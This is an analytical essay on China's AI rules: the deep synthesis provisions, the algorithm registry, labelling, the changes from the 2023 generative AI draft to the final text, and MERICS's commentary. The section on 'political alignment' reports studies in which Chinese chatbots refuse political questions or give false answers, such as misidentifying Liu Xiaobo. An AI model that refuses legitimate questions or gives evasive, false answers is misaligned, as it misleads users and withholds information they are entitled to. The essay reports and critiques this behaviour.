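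MERICS did comment on real-name registration in general, in *Fragmenting Cyberspace* (von Carnap, Hmaidi and colleagues, 2023). According to the report, the party made users identifiable to prevent them from organising online against its rule, and also to reduce fraud, though scams remain a major problem. A phone number is enough to identify someone because China links phone numbers to national identity documents. None of the 18 popular Chinese platforms that MERICS tested let people register with only an email address. These remarks are about online platforms as a whole, and the team finished most of its research in December 2022, before the deep synthesis rules took effect.

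MERICS's neglect of the deep synthesis rules led it to make a questionable claim in May 2023. *Forging and foundry industries + AI + Aligning university majors with strategic goals* called the CAC's draft rules on generative AI "the first attempt worldwide to regulate the impact of generative AI" and said that they built on the recommendation rules. The Deep Synthesis Provisions already covered software that writes text and answers questions, and they had been in force for three months when the draft came out, though the draft may have been the first to deal with generative AI under that name. The provisions also remained important in practice. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* found that most generative AI models, including Baidu's ERNIE Bot, registered under them.

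### The registry and labelling since 2023

Article 19 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions brought many more companies into the registry. It requires providers that can shape opinion or mobilise people, and their technical supporters, to file their algorithms and display their filing numbers on their websites and apps, with a link to the public entry.

The registry is now much larger. *China's AI Landscape*, an essay on the filings, examined more than 6,000 records of generative AI models, updated through November 2025. It used the CAC's lists of deep synthesis algorithms and generative AI services, which are now separate from the list of recommendation and similar algorithms. The total is therefore not directly comparable with the 30 entries of August 2022, most of which were not about generative AI. It may also overstate the number of products, since one product can require filings on both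 lists the essay used.

Filing has also become more like applying for permission. Companies submit their documents to the local branch of the CAC, which forwards them to the central office for approval before the tool appears in the registry, according to the WIRED article *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*. Developers of generative AI must show how they avoid 31 categories of risk, ranging from age and gender discrimination and psychological harm to "violating core socialist values". This requirement is better evidence for the two goals MERICS describes than anything in the first public entries, because each filing must address both harm to users and loyalty to official values.

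MERICS's doubts about the CAC's expertise may still be justified, because the registry's growth does not prove that officials understand algorithms any better. But the CAC can have power over a company without fully understanding its algorithm, since a company that cannot launch without approval has a strong reason to answer the regulator's questions.

China has also tightened its labelling rules. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, the measures that took effect on 1 September 2025 apply to online services that offer AI generation and synthesis. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes a chain in which providers label content, distribution platforms detect synthetic material, users declare what they upload, and regulators enforce the rules. Officials have called this a move from "principle-based" to "technology-enforced" rule of law.

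The Deep Synthesis Provisions relied mainly on the provider whose tool made the content. This left a gap when someone used a tool that did not comply with Chinese rules and then uploaded the result to a Chinese platform. The labelling duty for platforms in the Algorithm Provisions partly filled that gap, and the 2025 system gives platforms and users a larger role in identifying such content.

The 2025 measures did not replace the earlier rules. The 2019 rules on online audio and video still apply in cases that the 2025 measures do not fully cover. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* includes the deep synthesis rules in the current framework, alongside newer rules on AI ethics and human-like AI services. A company that publishes synthetic video in China may therefore have to check four sets of labelling duties.

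## The generative AI rules of 2023

The Deep Synthesis Provisions already applied to chatbots, but the success of ChatGPT led Chinese regulators to do more. By February 2023 they had told Tencent and the financial technology company Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, according to Angela Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On 11 April the CAC published the first version of its generative AI rules (the April draft) and took comments until 10 May. In July it issued the final Interim Measures with six other bodies, including the science ministry, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency.

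### From the draft to the final text

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the April draft in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives the final text in English.

| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public (Art. 2) | Services to the mainland public; research and internal use exempt (Art. 2) |
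| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Companies must take "effective measures" to improve the data in these respects (Art. 7) |
| Output | Must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | "Effective measures" to make it more accurate and reliable (Art. 4) |
| Prohibited output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat (Art. 15) | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model, report to the authorities (Art. 14) |
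| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All services to the public (Art. 6) | Services that can shape opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| Profiling of users | Banned (Art. 11) | No ban |
| Addiction and overreliance | Protection for all users (Art. 10) | Protection for minors (Art. 10) |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Warnings, suspension or termination, fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Warnings and suspension, no fines (Art. 21) |
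| Support for industry | One general article (Art. 3) | Several articles, covering chips, computing power and public training data (Arts. 3, 5, 6) |
| Official values | Output must reflect "Socialist Core Values" (Art. 4) | Providers and users must uphold them (Art. 4) |

The change on accuracy probably mattered most to developers. Language models predict likely words, so they can produce false statements even when their training data are accurate. Companies also train them on more internet text than anyone could check in full. The draft still made companies responsible for the result. The final text requires them to take effective steps to improve the data and the output. Sun and Zeng describe this as a shift from regulating outcomes to regulating conduct in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. Zhang compares the new standard to negligence.

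The final rules also dropped the three-month deadline for retraining, which could save companies a lot of money because training a large model is expensive. Companies must still correct a model that produces illegal content, for example by retraining it, and the final rules add a duty to report such content to the authorities.

The change in scope may be smaller than it looks. In the English translation, the draft covers the development and use of generative AI products as well as services to the public. But the Chinese sentence could mean that the rules apply only to those who develop or use such products to serve the public. The draft also did not define "the public". Sun and Zeng give the example of a service that a developer licenses to one company for internal use, where it was unclear whether the draft applied. The final text removed most of this doubt by listing the kinds of organisations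 that are exempt as long as they do not serve the public.

Some of the changes weakened protections for users. Companies may now build profiles from what people type into a chatbot, subject to other laws on personal information, and the protection against addiction no longer covers adults. The final text also dropped the draft's article on verifying users' identities, but this made little difference to chatbots because the Deep Synthesis Provisions still require verification. Other changes strengthened protections. The final text gives users clearer rights to see, copy and delete their personal information, and adds health to the grounds on which companies must prevent discrimination.

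The articles supporting industry contain few firm obligations. Article 3 commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security" and to "tolerant and cautious" regulation. Article 6 encourages companies to share computing resources and promises to open up more public data for training. The final text adds the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress to the data and cybersecurity laws that the draft cited as its legal basis.

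Several controls became stricter. The list of forbidden content now includes material that harms "the nation's image", although it no longer includes everything that might upset the economic or social order. Article 20 lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they do not comply with Chinese law. Article 19 requires companies to give inspectors technical support and explain their training data and algorithms to them. Unlike the Deep Synthesis Provisions, it also requires the inspectors to keep what they learn confidential.

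### The argument of August 2023

Arcesati and her MERICS colleague Vincent Brussee explained these changes in *China's censors back down on generative AI*, which first appeared in The Diplomat on 7 August 2023, eight days before the rules took effect. They argued that this was one of the first times the CAC had regulated AI in a field of intense geopolitical competition. Its earlier rules dealt with news feeds and deepfakes, where strict control did little to weaken China's position in its rivalry with the United States. Language models were different because the leadership considered them vital to the economy and to China's international position.

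The industry was already struggling because the United States had restricted exports in October 2022 of the advanced chips that companies need to train large models. Chinese experts then objected that nobody could guarantee the accuracy of billions of pieces of training data. MERICS concluded that the CAC had been receptive to these concerns, and that the regulation became one of the most heavily amended in the agency's history.

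Sun and Zeng give some support to the claim about industry, listing Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and Megvii, along with research institutes linked to the industry ministry, among those whose views appear to have influenced the final text. The companies commented on a specific draft and the CAC then changed the clauses that troubled them, which supports Arcesati's 2021 claim that many actors shape China's AI policy. This does not prove that the comments caused the changes. The CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, only 13 days after comments closed, so officials may already have been prepared to soften the rules.

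Zhang emphasises two other causes. One is bargaining inside the government, where the science ministry, the industry ministry and the planning agency all wanted to promote AI. The other is the economy. By June 2023 youth unemployment had passed 20 percent, and the crackdown on technology companies had wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value. The leadership therefore needed to reassure investors whether or not it was in a race with the United States. These explanations are compatible with MERICS's, but they suggest that its comment overstated the role of geopolitics.

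### MERICS's paraphrases and the law

MERICS described two of the changes inaccurately. It put "sufficient measures" in quotation marks and wrote that companies now had to take such measures "as a guarantee" of their data's accuracy. The translation that AGORA reproduces has "effective measures", and these only have to increase accuracy, not guarantee it. The CAC therefore conceded more on this point than MERICS reported.

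MERICS's error about scope, by contrast, makes the rules look more lenient than they are. MERICS wrote that the rules exempt from scrutiny applications that do not face the public, "such as LLMs [large language models] for medical diagnosis or industrial process automation". Article 2 exempts organisations that do not offer their generative AI to the public. It does not mention medicine or exempt any particular industry. A hospital whose doctors use a model to help with diagnosis is therefore exempt, but a company that offers patients a diagnostic chatbot is not. A developer that supplies the hospital is probably exempt too, since Sun and Zeng cite an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supported supply between such organisations.

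Although exempt from the Interim Measures, the hospital must still comply with the law on personal information, and health regulators have their own rules for medical devices that use AI.

MERICS similarly overstated the exemption in the Interim Measures when it wrote that "all research and development activities" are covered. Article 7 applies when companies that provide public services train their models. Baidu must therefore follow the Interim Measures when it chooses training data for the model behind Ernie Bot, its public chatbot, while a laboratory that never releases a chatbot is exempt.

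### How far the censors backed down

Other analysts agreed that the CAC had softened the rules. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, quoted by Teng (2023) for AFP, wrote that many of the strictest controls now gave way to promoting innovation. He thought the narrower scope might mean that Beijing believed it was in an AI race and had to remain competitive. Zhang went further, arguing that officials who favoured AI development had gained the upper hand over those who wanted strict control.

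But Zhang also pointed out that China was the first and only country to require a security assessment before companies could launch such services, which she regarded as a licensing requirement. The final text limited this requirement, which helps companies with specialised products, such as a tool that writes product descriptions. The limit probably does little for general chatbots, because they can answer questions about politics. Zhang also reported that the authorities had Apple remove about a hundred generative AI apps from its Chinese app store. The removals came at the start of August 2023, around the same time as MERICS's comment.

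Companies also remain responsible for what their chatbots write. Article 9 treats them as "producers of online information content", a category in the CAC's 2019 rules that covers people and organisations that make or publish content. Sun and Zeng think the category fits AI companies poorly, since users' prompts lead to the content, and they think it is still unclear how far the companies' responsibility extends. That uncertainty gives companies a reason to be cautious about politics.

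MERICS's headline "China's censors back down" is only partly right. The CAC gave up technical demands that companies could hardly have met, and it left research and internal uses alone, but it kept its power over which chatbots reach the public and what content they may produce. MERICS qualified the headline in the text, where it predicted that the CAC would remain wary of public chatbots.

MERICS also argued that censorship was a major reason for China's regulation of algorithms but not the only one. Its evidence came mostly from other rules and campaigns, including protections for minors and the elderly and action against scams and AI-generated drug prescriptions. Zhang disagrees about generative AI. She thinks the Interim Measures offer the public little protection and mainly target content, and she expects lenient enforcement on other matters, especially against large AI companies. The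 removal of the profiling ban supports her view, while the duties on discrimination, personal information and complaints support MERICS, though they mostly repeat existing law. Apart from censorship, the clearest motive in the Interim Measures is industrial development, and consumer protection is considerably less evident.

### The political alignment problem

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system behave as people intend. MERICS wrote that Chinese companies also had a "political alignment problem", because they had to find technical ways to keep a model's output within the party's limits as far as possible. This is harder than censoring social media, where a platform can delete a post or block a keyword. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, and users can phrase the same question in many ways.

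Companies can remove politically sensitive material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain questions, and filter what users type and what the model writes. Developers must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The CAC checks the results. In a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive content.

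The best evidence on the results is *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a 2026 study by Pan and Xu. They asked four Chinese and five foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics, on subjects such as protests, dissidents and ethnic minorities. They repeated each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The foreign models refused less than 3 percent of the time.

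One Chinese model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 8 percent of BaiChuan's and 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models. Companies may therefore be solving the problem differently, some mainly through refusals and others by letting the model give evasive or false answers.

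Pan and Xu considered whether training data alone could explain the gap between Chinese and foreign models, since Chinese text has been censored for decades. If it could, Chinese models should answer much more freely in English. They refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that weaker technology was not the main cause.

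The study acknowledges that it cannot show that the Interim Measures caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the rules took effect, refused much less often than the others. This is consistent with the rules having made models more cautious, but one model is weak evidence, and its developer may have made different choices. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes the same pattern in a smaller set of tests. None of the three main chatbots it describes would give any information about Liu.

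### Did the rules hold back Chinese AI?

MERICS predicted in 2023 that the rules would not risk "killing innovation and chilling private tech firms". Its later work mostly supports this, with one exception. In *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* (September 2024), the MERICS analyst Wendy Chang blamed "heavy state-imposed regulatory requirements" for China's late start. The first eight approved models reached the public only in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT. The need for approval seems to have delayed Chinese companies, which the 2023 comment did not consider.

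The delay did not last. Chang counted 117 approved models by September 2024 and found many of them competitive despite strict rules on their data and output. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reported another 48 in January and February 2026, and a later Digital Policy Alert notice added 72 for March and April. Cao's *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (2026) cited official figures showing that China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

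Chinese models also became much better. MERICS's July 2025 report *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* found that China was closing in on the United States in models and applications. In March 2025, Chinese models held five of the top 20 places on Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which volunteers compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. DeepSeek's R1 was sixth.

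MERICS attributed this mainly to open-source software, private funding and talented engineers. Direct state support for models was limited, though some local governments paid 20 to 50 percent of startups' computing costs, a kind of help that Article 6 encourages. The report also noted that Chinese and American restrictions had helped local developers by keeping foreign models out of China. The CAC's rules may therefore have benefited Chinese companies in one respect, by keeping out their strongest competitors, even though they also required the companies to censor their chatbots.

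By 2026 Chinese AI's main weakness was in the most advanced models. MERICS's *China’s AI competition strategy*, which Chang wrote after DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, described many Chinese models as "decent, but not cutting-edge". Their strengths were low prices and availability. Seven of the ten best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese. MERICS's earlier report had named the shortage of advanced chips as a serious obstacle, and its later work gives little sign that content rules explain the remaining gap.

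The forecast was right but undemanding, because an industry can grow quickly and still lose something to regulation. Nobody knows which products companies decided not to launch for fear of making a political mistake. The growth in filings doesn't show this, because filings only cover services that completed the process.

### The missing general law

The Interim Measures were meant to be temporary, and Zhang thought this weakened their signal to investors. They were still in use in 2026, when the CAC was publishing lists of services that had filed under them. The State Council put a general AI law on its legislative plan in June 2023, but China still has no such law. Regulators continue to issue separate rules for particular technologies, which Legal 500 calls "small-incision" legislation.

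The leadership has not dropped the idea of the law. In July 2026 the planning agency called for faster work on it, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. Interim rules on human-like AI services took effect the same month. The CAC also announced that the first stage of a new campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, so its more tolerant approach of 2023 did not mean light enforcement.

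A general AI law could remove exemptions that companies obtained in 2023. Sun and Zeng noted that a model law drafted at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute that often advises on legislation, did not appear to be limited to services for the public. If lawmakers took the same approach, the law could cover the internal and industrial uses that the Interim Measures exempt.
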